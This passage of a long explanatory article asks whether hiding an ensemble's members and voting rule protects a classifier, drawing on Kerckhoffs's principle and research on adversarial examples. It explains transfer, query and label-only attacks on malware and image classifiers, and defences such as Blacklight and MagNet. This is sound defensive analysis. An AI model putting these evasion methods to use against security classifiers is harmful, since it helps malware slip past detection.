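# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret ensembles: does hiding the models and the voting rule protect a classifier?

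## Kerckhoffs's principle, ensembles and the two ways to attack a hidden model

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The key is a small secret that is easy to replace and that use of the system does not reveal. An ensemble is a group of machine-learning models whose outputs a program combines into one answer, for example by majority vote. Attackers can craft inputs that fool a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "malware" and "harmless". To defend against this, some designers run several models at once and keep secret which models they run or how the votes count. Cryptographers have distrusted secrets of that kind since the nineteenth century. How much of their distrust applies to classifiers depends on what an attacker needs to know, which may be very little.

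### The principle and the reasons for it

The principle is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His 1883 *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for an army's cipher. Nobody disputed the last three, which concern use by telegraph, portability and ease of handling. The first three were contentious. They required that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, that it not require secrecy and be able to fall into enemy hands without harm, and that the correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. Cryptographers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle.

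His reason was the number of people who would share the secret. By "secret" he meant the material part of a system, its tables, code dictionaries and machines, and he expressly excluded the key. If many officers carry these things, the enemy may capture them in any engagement those officers fight, even if nobody commits treason. An army that depends on a secret dictionary therefore has to restrict it to a few commanders, which defeats much of its purpose. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also gave the example of a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet during Napoleon's war in Spain and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

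The third requirement matters as much as the second. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, an introduction to a reprint of the article, Gantmann and Akhawe point out that readers often forget the clause on replacing the key. If the enemy captures a dictionary, the whole army has to print and distribute another, whereas two correspondents who lose a key word can agree on a new one. Kerckhoffs thought the freedom to change keys essential but called it a deceptive advantage, one that an army could not count on through a long campaign. He also rejected the argument that a battlefield cipher needs to hold for only three or four hours. He argued that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later message in the same key.

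Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built the principle into his mathematical model of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He modelled a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key, and assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every transformation and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Real codebreakers often do not know which type of cipher they face, so Shannon allowed the type to count as part of the key. A codebreaker who suspects three types gives each a probability and proceeds as before. Shannon considered the assumption pessimistic and hence safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

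In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, extended the rule from ciphers to computer systems. Their paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists "open design" as one of eight design principles. Levchenko (2017) reprints the passage in the lecture slides *Principles*. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than attackers' ignorance. Separating the keys from the mechanism lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it, and lets a sceptical user check that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

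These arguments are practical. Many people know a system's design, so it leaks. Because all users share the design, one leak harms them all, and a design is much harder to replace than a key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends the point beyond ciphers, arguing that every secret in a security system could cause it to break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

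### Security through obscurity and its defenders

Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design to protect it. Cryptographers use the phrase critically, partly because they think secrecy keeps out the people who would find the flaws. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argue from the history of cryptography that open discussion has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that a system's designers had missed.

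Some people still defend secrecy, though usually in modest terms. Saltzer and Schroeder record in a footnote that people used to military security accepted that a mechanism must not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but still wanted to keep its design secret because this makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of detection. An attacker who has to probe an unfamiliar system makes mistakes that a guard may notice. CERIAS, an information security centre at Purdue University, goes further in a post, arguing that obscurity "actually works in many cases", though vendors and operators should not make it their primary protection. Steven Bellovin, in a passage quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, similarly says that a designer should assume the opponent knows the system in detail, but may still keep it secret as one more hurdle. His example is the German Enigma machine.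 British codebreakers lost time because they did not know how its builders had wired the keyboard to the rotors, and the key did not control that wiring.

Both camps want a system that stays secure after its design is disclosed, but they disagree about whether secrecy is worth adding. The argument for adding it is hard to apply to classifiers because it assumes the system is already secure without secrecy, as a sound cipher is. If a designer hides an ensemble because attackers can easily fool it once they know its members, secrecy is its only protection.

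Ed Felten, a computer scientist who commented on the CERIAS post in 2008, noted that one can calculate the exact odds of guessing a random key, but not the odds that an opponent will work out a design. The defender of a secret ensemble may therefore be right that secrecy helps and still have no idea by how much, unless somebody runs the attack.

### What an ensemble can hide

Suppose five models each classify a file as malware or harmless, and the file is blocked if at least three classify it as malware. If each model errs on one file in ten and the errors are independent, the majority errs on fewer than one file in a hundred, because at least three models must be wrong on the same file. This is the usual reason for building an ensemble, and it depends on the models failing on different files. An attacker tries to break that condition by looking for a file on which several models fail at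 once.

The defender can hide three things about this system: the members, their weights and the voting rule. The members and weights together make up the ensemble's composition. Each of the three affects how much work the attacker has. Say that all five models currently answer yes to a malicious file:

- With equal weights and a majority vote, the attacker must change the file until three members answer no.
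- With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a rule that blocks a file when the yes answers carry more than half the weight, two members are enough, provided that one of them is the heaviest: the remaining yes answers then carry at most half the weight.
- If a single yes blocks the file, the attacker must turn all five. That rule is hard on attackers and on everybody else: with the error rate above, at least one model would raise a false alarm on about 41% of harmless files.

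In the second case, an attacker who knows the weights can concentrate on two models and ignore the rest, while one who doesn't may waste effort on the two lowest-weighted models, which together have only a fifth of the vote. Secrecy therefore does offer the benefit that defenders hope for.

Shannon's first answer lets us describe the secret in a cryptographer's terms. If the defender draws five members from a public pool of twenty models, the choice among the 15,504 possible groups is in effect a key, though a very small one by the standards of ciphers. If the attacker does not know the pool either, there are more possibilities, but the attacker's ignorance is harder to measure and the secret looks more like a design than a key.

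### How attackers fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misjudges it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual formal definition, in which the attacker starts from a natural input x and looks for an input x′ that the model gets wrong while the distance D(x, x′) stays below a small limit ε. For images, a common choice of distance lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε, so people still see the same picture. For malware, the size of the change matters less, because the attacker only needs the altered program to still do its harmful work.

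An attack is easiest with white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's internal parameters. The attacker can then calculate the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the model's answer changes. The procedure is the same for a known ensemble, except that the attacker uses the members' combined output instead of a single model's.

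In a grey-box setting the attacker knows part of the system, for example the type of model but not its parameters. In a black-box setting the attacker sees only the system's answers. Carlini and colleagues stress that black-box access varies in how many queries the attacker can make, whether they see probabilities or only the predicted class, and whether they have the training data. Knowledge is separate from access. Vassilev, presenting a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists query access among an attacker's capabilities and classifies grey-box and black-box settings by the attacker's knowledge. A secret ensemble reduces the attacker's knowledge, but the attacker can still query it unless the defender also limits access.

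Without the parameters, the attacker has two main routes.

**The transfer attack** needs no contact with the target until the final attempt. The attacker obtains a surrogate model to stand in for the target, either by training one on similar data or by downloading one that does the same task. Because the attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, the gradient method can produce an adversarial example against it. The attacker then sends that example to the target, which often misjudges it too, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features and so share mistakes. The attacker needs to know the task and roughly what sort of data or models the defender used. A careful attacker builds the example against several surrogates at once, so that it depends less on the quirks of any one. Hiding the members weakens this attack to the extent that it leaves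 the attacker with worse surrogates. If the hidden members are ordinary models similar to public ones, hiding them probably doesn't weaken it much.

In a **query attack**, the attacker submits a variant of the input to the target, reads the answer, and uses it to choose the next variant. The attacker's effort is measured by the query count, the number of calls to the target that the attack needs. In a score-based attack, the target returns probabilities. If a small change to some pixels lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker keeps the change and tries another. With enough such comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient. An ensemble that reports "four of five models agree" also returns a score, though a coarse one.

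A decision-based attack needs only the final label. The attacker starts from an input that already receives the wrong label they want for the original picture, such as a picture of something else, and moves it in a straight line towards the original until the label changes. By halving the interval with each query, the attacker can locate the crossing point to within about a thousandth of the line's length in ten queries. The attacker then takes small steps along the boundary between the two labels, keeping those that bring the input closer to the original while the label stays wrong. After enough steps, the input looks like the original but the target still misclassifies it.

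Neither kind of query attack uses the ensemble's members, weights or voting rule, because the attacker can treat five models and a vote as one function with one boundary. Secrecy can still matter indirectly, since an attacker who knew the members might need fewer queries or none, but the attack can succeed without uncovering the secret. Classifiers differ from ciphers in this respect, because a codebreaker who lacks the key cannot query the cipher machine to find out whether a guess at the message is getting closer.

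An attacker can also combine the two routes. Carlini and colleagues cite 2017 work by Papernot and others on defences that spoil the gradient so that gradient-based attacks fail. An attacker can recover useful gradients for such a model by querying it and collecting its labels.

### Two tests for a legitimate secret

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle directly to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even where the attacker has only black-box access. They do allow a defender to hold back a small amount of information, as a cryptographer holds back a key, but the defender should justify doing so. Such a secret should generally pass two tests:

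1. It must be easily replaceable. If it leaks, an efficient procedure must exist for generating a new one.
2. It must be nonextractable. An attacker who can query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret.

In their example of a secret that fails, the defender adds a single fixed random vector to the model's output. Suppose the model gives an input the scores 0.70 and 0.30, and the deployed system returns 0.75 and 0.25. An attacker who knows the model, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, can compute the expected scores and subtract them from the returned ones, which recovers the vector (0.05, −0.05) after one query. The defender can easily draw another vector, but the next query reveals that one too.

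A defender may draw fresh randomness for each input, provided that the attacker is allowed to know the distribution it comes from. Each draw is used only once, so the secret is replaced automatically, and earlier answers do not help the attacker predict the next draw. An ensemble can do this by choosing its members at random for each input, and MagNet, a defence from 2017, relied on a similar random choice. A defence can pass the tests and still be weak, because an attacker who knows the distribution can look for an input that fools most of the possible draws. If the attacker finds one, keeping each draw secret gives little protection.

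No fixed ensemble could pass the second test if it is read literally, because every answer depends on the ensemble's composition and so carries some information about it. A literal reading would be a problem for ciphers too. Shannon calculated that a cipher which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet some 30 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one possible solution. He therefore treated the work needed to find that solution as a separate question, and two ciphers with equally many keys can differ greatly in this. A workable test for an ensemble is likewise how many queries and how much computing an attacker needs to learn enough about the composition to be useful.

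Carlini and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating a defence should assume the attacker knows everything except a secret that passes the tests, and should run an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. They see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except to show that the defence fails even then. For a secret ensemble, a test in which the attacker uses one unrelated surrogate and standard settings would thus give little evidence of robustness. The evaluator should at least give the attacker the pool of candidate members and the possible voting rules, and withhold only the choice among them.

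## What an extra key bit costs the attacker, and what an extra model costs

A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so adding one bit doubles the work of a brute-force attack, in which the attacker tries every key in turn. The two correspondents only have to store one more bit. Some ciphers also take a little longer to run with a longer key. AES, the standard cipher in most current software, puts each block of data through 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the user's computer does about 40% more work while the attacker's search becomes 2¹²⁸ times longer. Defenders who can gain so much security with so little extra work have little reason to hide the design as well. Each model added to a secret ensemble also adds something the attacker doesn't know, but it takes the defender much more work than adding a key bit.

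### Double DES

A longer key does not always deliver its full value. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key and therefore about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, which fast computers can search. An obvious repair is to encrypt every message twice with two independent keys. The user then does twice the work and holds 112 secret bits, and an attacker who tried every pair of keys would need up to 2¹¹² trials. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a much shorter route in 1977, the meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker needs a message P and its double encryption C, and proceeds as follows:

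1. Encrypt P under every possible first key, and store the 2⁵⁶ results in a table, each with the key that produced it.
2. Decrypt C under every possible second key, and look up each result in the table.
3. Treat every match as a candidate pair, since the two correct keys must produce the same middle value.

This takes 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ cipher operations. DES works on 64-bit blocks, so about 2⁴⁸ wrong key pairs will match by chance, and the attacker eliminates them with a second known message. The main obstacle is storing the table, which fills about 1.1 exabytes at 15 bytes an entry. An attacker with less storage can build it in pieces and repeat step 2 for each piece.

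Encrypting twice with two keys doubles the work of every encryption but adds only about one bit of security. The attacker can search for each key separately and then match the results, so the work of the two searches adds instead of multiplying. A third encryption does help, because an attacker who meets in the middle still has to search two keys together on one side, which takes about 2¹¹² steps.

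### What each side pays for an extra model

A defender with N members must train and maintain N models and run all of them on every call by every user. Parallel hardware can reduce the delay but not the computation. In a query attack, the attacker still faces a single decision boundary. The attacker's bill is the number of queries times the price of each, and the number of queries depends on the boundary's shape. That shape doesn't guarantee that attacking N members takes N times as many queries as attacking one.

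Some defenders assume that the attacker's work adds up across models. De Lucia and Cotton (2020), in *A Network Security Classifier Defense*, propose a chain of classifiers for network traffic, each of which looks at different features. If the first classifier finds the traffic malicious, the system reports it; otherwise the next classifier decides. In their example, one classifier detects a botnet by its packet sizes and another by the domain names it contacts. They add up the time needed to defeat each classifier, using assumed times of 336 hours for one and 672 for the other, or 1,008 hours in all. They acknowledge that the defender has to spend resources on every classifier.

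Even on this favourable account, the attacker's work grows by addition, as it does in double DES. The sum could be too high, because if one change to the traffic fools both classifiers, the attacker needs only the hours it takes to fool the harder one. It could also be too low, since a change that fools one classifier may make the other more likely to flag the traffic. The attacker also spends these hours only once, to develop the attack, whereas the defender runs the additional classifier for as long as the system is in use.

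### Published query counts

The number of queries needed to attack a single model is well documented. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) attacked six standard image classifiers while seeing only the final label. They used 1,000 photographs per model from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and changed no pixel by more than 5% of its range. Their attack keeps a pattern that sets whether to raise or lower each pixel value. At each step it makes two candidates from this pattern, flipping one block for the first and a neighbouring block for the second, then finds which candidate fools the model with the smaller change.

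RayS, an earlier attack, measured each candidate's distance to the boundary by repeated halving, which took about ten queries per candidate. ADBA tries a single size of change on both candidates, and if only one of them fools the model, the attack keeps that one. With a well-chosen size, this happens about half the time, so the attack needs two attempts on average, or four queries. The faster of two versions averaged 198 queries on the classifier VGG19 and 686 on ResNet-50, and succeeded on more than 99% of images on every model. Its median was at most 273, so a minority of difficult images raised the averages. The average query count thus differed by a factor of three and a half between single models, and any comparison with an ensemble has to take that into account.

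Attacks of this kind still keep needing fewer queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) treats ADBA as the best existing attack of its type and proposes a better starting point. ADBA begins by raising every pixel, while the new attack derives its first pattern from the picture's frequency statistics, without using any queries. The researchers also tried fitting the pattern to the frequencies a particular architecture is most sensitive to. This helped little when they had the right architecture and hurt a lot when they had the wrong one, so they left it out, and the attack does not use the architecture that a defender might hide.

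By a formula in the same paper, an attacker who guesses patterns at random for a small picture of 3,072 pixel values might need about 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses for an even chance of finding one that points even slightly in the right direction. A key that took that many guesses to find would offer respectable protection. Real attacks need only hundreds of queries because a partly correct pattern already brings the picture closer to the boundary, so the attacker can improve it block by block. The paper cites evidence that an attacker who gets the signs right for the most important 20–30% of pixel values succeeds more than 70% of the time.

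There is much less evidence on ensembles. The closest comparison is in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), which ran score-based attacks on models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The Square attack changes random square patches of a picture and keeps the changes that lower the score. QueryNet trains surrogate models on the target's answers and uses them to choose its queries. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each target still classified correctly.

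| Target | No attack | Square, 100 queries | Square, 2,500 queries | QueryNet, 100 queries | QueryNet, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One WideResNet-28 | 94.8 | 39.4 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 0.03 |
| Three ResNet-20s | 88.6 | 56.3 | 23.9 | 16.4 | 8.5 |
| One WideResNet-28 with altered scores | 94.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 50.0 | 49.6 |

Square needed 100 queries per image to reduce the single model to 39% accuracy, and between 100 and 2,500 to do the same to the ensemble. The attacker therefore needed 1 to 25 times as many queries against the ensemble. We can't attribute any increase to the number of members, because the members were also a smaller, different type of network and were trained to have different weaknesses. At 100 queries, QueryNet, the stronger attack, almost eliminated the difference between the ensemble and the single model.

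*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports results for query attacks on random forests, whose decision trees vote, and on XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees. It gives a robustness index, on which higher is better, but no query counts. On a set of network intrusions, the random forest scored 0.806 against ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input, and 0.184 against Square. An evaluator who had run only ZOO would have thought the forest fairly safe. ZOO largely fails against XGBoost because a tree's output moves in jumps, so a small change usually gives no slope to follow. The paper attributes the random forest's different behaviour to averaging, which smooths the boundary. Combining members can therefore give an attacker who estimates gradients a signal that a jagged model would not provide.

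*CARE* (2024) tested ensembles of neural networks, trees, and both on data such as network traffic and Twitter spam. Adaptive attacks fooled the ensembles more than half the time on every dataset. Again, the paper doesn't report how many queries the attacks used.

None of these studies compares the number of queries needed to attack one model with the number needed to attack an ensemble of several models of the same type with the same training, so the claim that the query count barely changes as members are added has only partial support. Query attacks don't have to deal with members one at a time, and QueryNet's early results were nearly the same for one model and three. But Square plainly did worse against the ensemble, and a factor near 25 for two extra models would be more than a doubling per model.

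### The bill for an attack of 800 queries

Suppose a service answers 10 million calls a day and charges a tenth of a cent per call. An attack takes 800 queries, slightly more than ADBA's average on any of its six targets. The operator replaces one model with nine, and we assume for now that the attack still takes 800 queries.

| | One model | Nine models, same price | Nine models, ninefold price |
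|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs a day for ordinary calls | 10 million | 90 million | 90 million |
| Calls for one attack | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Attacker's bill | $0.80 | $0.80 | $7.20 |
| Daily bill for all 10 million calls | $10,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

If the price stays the same, the operator pays for 80 million extra model runs a day, including the 6,400 that the attack itself causes. If the operator passes the cost on, the attacker's bill grows linearly with the number of members, as the defender's does. One attack then costs $6.40 more, and the day's traffic costs $80,000 more. Attackers as a group would pay as much extra as everyone else only if there were 12,500 such attacks a day. Eight extra key bits would multiply a brute-force attacker's work by 256 and barely change ordinary users' bills.

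The conclusion depends on how many queries the attack needs. If the query count also rose ninefold, the attacker would pay 81 times as much, or $64.80. If it doubled with every added model, the attack would take 204,800 queries and cost about $1,840, and adding models would start to work like lengthening a key. Anyone relying on that growth would have to measure it first.

Some answers can also be riskier for the attacker than others. A service might suspend an account after ten inputs that it classifies as malware, while answers of "harmless" carry almost no risk. Of the ten halving queries that locate a boundary crossing, perhaps five come back as malware. An attacker can instead start from the harmless end of the line and move in steps of 1/32 of its length until the answer changes, then cover the last interval in steps of 1/1,024. That takes up to 64 queries but produces only two malware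 answers. Penalising malware answers makes the attack harder without burdening honest users much, and it works equally well with one model or nine. If the classifier runs on the attacker's own computer, as antivirus software often does, there is no account to suspend, and the only limit is computing time. At 10 milliseconds per model, 800 queries take 8 seconds against one model and 72 seconds against nine.

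A transfer attack makes no queries until the final attempt, so multiplying the price per query by nine adds less than a cent. The attacker's costs are for surrogates, and the attacker can combine models too. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) tested attacks with one to ten surrogates. More surrogates raised the success rate and lowered the median query count, even when the added surrogate was not very accurate. Adding VGG11 to the attacker's set raised success against the larger, related VGG16 from 54% to 85%. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets after each answer from the target. With 20 surrogates, attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label succeeded more than 90% of the time, with an average of three queries per picture. The targets were single models, so these figures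 don't show how a voting ensemble would have fared.

An attacker runs surrogates only on the few inputs under attack, whereas a defender runs every ensemble member on every input. With 20 surrogates and 100 gradient steps, each attempt takes 2,000 gradient calculations. Three attempts take 6,000, far fewer than the defender's 80 million extra model runs a day. The attacker can reduce the computation further by using only some of the surrogates at each step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), using two of four surrogates at each step instead of all four lowered average success across eight targets from 45.2% to 44.4%, but cut running time from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and memory from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes. Success ranged from 28% to 79% depending on the target, so pure transfer remains unreliable against some models.

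### How large the secret is

Suppose the defender who draws five models from a public pool of 20 also keeps the vote threshold secret. The threshold can be anywhere from one vote to five, so the 15,504 possible groups become 77,520 configurations, or about 16.2 bits. A DES key has roughly 930 billion times as many possible values.

If each answer is only "malware" or "harmless", it carries at most one bit, because it can at best split the remaining configurations in half. An attacker who wants to identify the configuration therefore needs at least 17 queries, and usually more, since most inputs split the configurations very unevenly. If 99% of configurations would give the same answer to each input, an answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, and the attacker would need about 200 queries. An attacker who chooses inputs on which the public models disagree needs fewer queries.

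Checking the configurations against the answers takes little compute. The attacker runs each of the 20 public models on the 200 inputs, 4,000 runs in total, and then counts the votes for each group, which takes about 3.1 million short sums. The attacker doesn't have to run 77,520 ensembles, because, as in the attack on double DES, the attacker computes the parts separately and combines them afterwards.

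Extra members add little to this secret. Using six members instead of five gives 232,560 configurations, or 17.8 bits, which is a gain of 1.6 bits for 20% more model runs on every call. Doubling the public pool to 40 models while keeping five members gives 21.7 bits with no extra model runs, but that is still far shorter than a modern key.

Private training makes the secret far larger. Even a small neural network has hundreds of thousands of parameters, and an attacker who lacks the training data has no list of candidates to check. If the attacker had the data and the exact procedure, the secret would shrink to the random seed, though each guess would require a full training run. But the attacker probably doesn't need the parameters. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale set by the number of queries, and an attacker can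 succeed well before reaching the white-box end.

An attacker may need only a model similar to the secret ones. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tested SHIELD, a defence for image classifiers, against attackers who had some or all of its four members. An attacker with one member cut the ensemble's accuracy to 20.3%, averaged over the four possible choices, and an attacker with all four cut it to 1.7%. Keeping three members secret therefore protected only about a fifth of the images. In a second version of SHIELD, whose members' parameters were less closely related, attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label transferred less well. The protection came from differences between the members, and a defender can keep many bits secret even when the members are similar.

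### When extra models do help

An ensemble may force the attacker to make a larger change to the input. Suppose all five members classify a file as malware, and that as the file is changed in one direction, they switch to benign at distances of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A majority vote switches when the third member does, at distance 4, which is no better than a typical member. But an attacker facing a single model can search for the direction in which that model switches soonest, while flipping a majority vote requires a direction in which three members switch after a small change. If the members are weak in different directions, the smallest change that flips the vote may be much larger, and the attack may fail within the permitted change or need more queries.

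Some training methods aim for this. *DVERGE* (2020) trains ensemble members to have different vulnerabilities, and its ensembles became more robust to both transfer and white-box attacks as members were added. The trend was less clear for the other ensemble methods in the paper. An improvement that holds under white-box access doesn't depend on secrecy, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. *What's in the box?!* (2021) reports experiments on models that were trained to have different weaknesses and would be deployed separately. Attacks built from several of the models reduced those models' accuracy to nearly zero, but any model not used to build the attack kept high accuracy, so it mattered whether the attacker knew which model was deployed.

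Two papers also claim benefits for ensembles that rely on secrets. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that query attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time against a keyed ensemble and almost always against single keyed models. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) proves that, for a suitable random ensemble, a query's answer is very likely to be independent of any one member.

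Choosing members at random for each call is another way to make queries less informative. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train many classifiers on different subsets of the input features and let a random few answer each call, so the defender runs only those few. They measure the defence by the number of queries an attacker needs to evade it, and report a significant improvement on synthetic data. The attack they assume finds the decision boundary by binary search, and a random answer near the boundary can send the search the wrong way.

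An attacker can, however, repeat a query and take the majority answer. If 90% of the possible selections would classify an input as malicious, the majority of three answers is right about 97% of the time. If only 60% would, the attacker needs about 65 answers to be 95% sure. Randomness therefore forces the attacker to make many more queries close to the boundary than elsewhere. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) object to noise defences in general because attackers can average over the noise or make more queries.

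Javeri and colleagues instead change the returned probabilities by a fixed rule, so that the attacker's estimated gradient points away from the useful direction while the top label stays the same. They report lower attack success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Their theorem gives an upper bound on how far a gradient-estimating attacker remains from finishing after a given number of steps, and the defence makes that bound larger. A larger bound weakens the attacker's guarantee but doesn't prove that the attack takes longer, so the evidence that the defence works is experimental.

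The altered scores in the table above work on a similar principle. With them, a single model withstood Square much better than the three-member ensemble did, with about 14% more running time per picture. Accuracy after 100 queries dropped from 81% to 57% when the attacker knew the rule and searched in the opposite direction, but a revised rule kept it at 76%. Part of the original protection had come from the attacker's ignorance of the rule, and the designers recovered most of it by planning for an attacker who knew the rule. Neither defence changes the label, so neither should hinder a label-only attack such as ADBA.

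### Detecting runs of similar queries

A defender can also make a query attack harder by refusing to answer it. The attacker must submit many variants of one picture, which honest users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector based on this difference. It rounds the pixel values, slides a short window along the picture, and computes a hash, a scrambled fixed-length code, for each position. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. The service rejects any new picture that shares more than a set number of hashes with an earlier one. It compares fingerprints across all accounts, so the attacker gains nothing by opening new ones.

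In tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries. The exception, an attack that starts from a different picture, took up to about 40. When they rejected every detected query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On one task, Blacklight recognised 98.3% of the queries of a leading label-only attack. An attacker who gets answers to only the other 1.7% needs roughly 47,000 queries to obtain 800 answers.

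This method uses far fewer of the defender's resources than extra models do. For 10 million calls a day, storing 50 hashes of 32 bytes per call takes 16 gigabytes, while a nine-member ensemble needs 80 million additional model runs. The method also has a proper key, because the hashes include a random value that the defender can replace every day. This value should keep an attacker who knows the whole algorithm from predicting the fingerprint.

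The 0% figure comes from attacks designed without the detector in mind. Li and colleagues also tried several countermeasures and report that Blacklight withstood them well, but an attacker can look for larger steps that stay below the matching threshold, or wait for the defender to clear the stored fingerprints. At five queries after each daily clearing, an attack of 800 queries would take 160 days. A transfer attack submits a single finished picture, so the detector has no earlier variant to match it against.

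## MagNet: a secret random choice among autoencoders (2017)

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) is a defence for image classifiers that compares each picture with normal data instead of with earlier queries, so it can also reject the single picture submitted in a transfer attack. It runs in front of an existing classifier. Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker knows everything about that classifier, so only MagNet's own parts can be kept secret.

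### Rejecting odd pictures and repairing the rest

Those parts are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to copy their input to their output. An autoencoder works from a simplified internal description of the picture, so it learns the regularities of the pictures it trains on. Meng and Chen train theirs only on normal pictures. The copy of a normal picture is then close to the original, while the copy of an unusual one differs more. MagNet uses this in two steps:

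1. Detectors copy the picture and measure the distance between picture and copy. If the distance exceeds a threshold, MagNet rejects the picture. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejects at most 0.1% of normal pictures. For CIFAR-10 they add detectors that run the classifier on both the picture and its copy, and reject the picture if the two sets of probabilities differ too much.
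2. If the picture passes every detector, another autoencoder, the reformer, copies it, and the classifier receives only the copy. Copying pulls the picture back towards normal data, which tends to remove a small adversarial change.

A large change produces a large copying error and fails step 1, while a small one passes the detectors, but the reformer usually removes it. Meng and Chen tested this with attacks designed against the classifier alone. MagNet rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the adversarial digits for nine of ten attacks, and more than 75% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures for all ten. It lowered accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures from 90.6% to 86.8%.

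An attacker with MagNet's parameters can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one larger network and follow its gradient. Meng and Chen tried this, and every adversarial example they produced fooled the reformer. They did not know how to build a classifier that withstands such an attacker, so they turned to hiding the parameters.

### Autoencoders as keys

Meng and Chen write that "the security of a good cipher relies on the diversity of its keys", provided that nobody has a better attack than trying every key. By analogy, they train a collection of autoencoders and pick one at random for each session, each set of pictures or each picture. In their grey-box setting, the attacker knows the autoencoders' structure, training data and training procedure, but not their parameters. They assume that the attacker cannot predict which autoencoder is picked, and that an adversarial example built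 against one rarely works against another. The attacker would then have to fool the whole collection at once, and the defender could make that harder by adding autoencoders.

To keep the autoencoders different, Meng and Chen train them together and minimise

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), m(x)),

where aeᵢ(x) is the copy that autoencoder i makes of the picture x, m(x) is the average of all the copies, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two pictures. The first sum penalises bad copies. The second rewards each autoencoder for departing from the average, and α sets how much that counts. A larger α gives more variety and worse copies. The term makes the copies different, but two different copies can both preserve the change that fools the classifier.

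MagNet's grey-box test used eight autoencoders, trained with α = 0.2, as reformers for CIFAR-10. It left out the detectors because the chosen attack could handle only one network. When MagNet used the autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, accuracy was 0% or 0.1%. With any of the other seven, it was between 90.5% and 94.1%. Picking an autoencoder at random gave about 81%, as expected when one pick in eight is the targeted autoencoder.

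A secret choice among eight autoencoders is a three-bit key, so all the protection in this test came from the low transfer of attacks between autoencoders. The test also favoured the defence, because Meng and Chen ran the attack at its lowest confidence setting, where it looks for the smallest change that fools the one autoencoder it was built on. They note that high-confidence examples often transfer better, but thought it unfair to use them without the detectors. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that Meng and Chen had not tried an attack that averages over all eight autoencoders, which Adam and colleagues expected to add only trivial computation.

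### Thirty-two autoencoders of the attacker's own

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, had already run a similar attack, with even less information. They didn't know the defender's autoencoders at all, so they trained 32 of their own. For each picture x they then searched for an altered picture x′ that minimises

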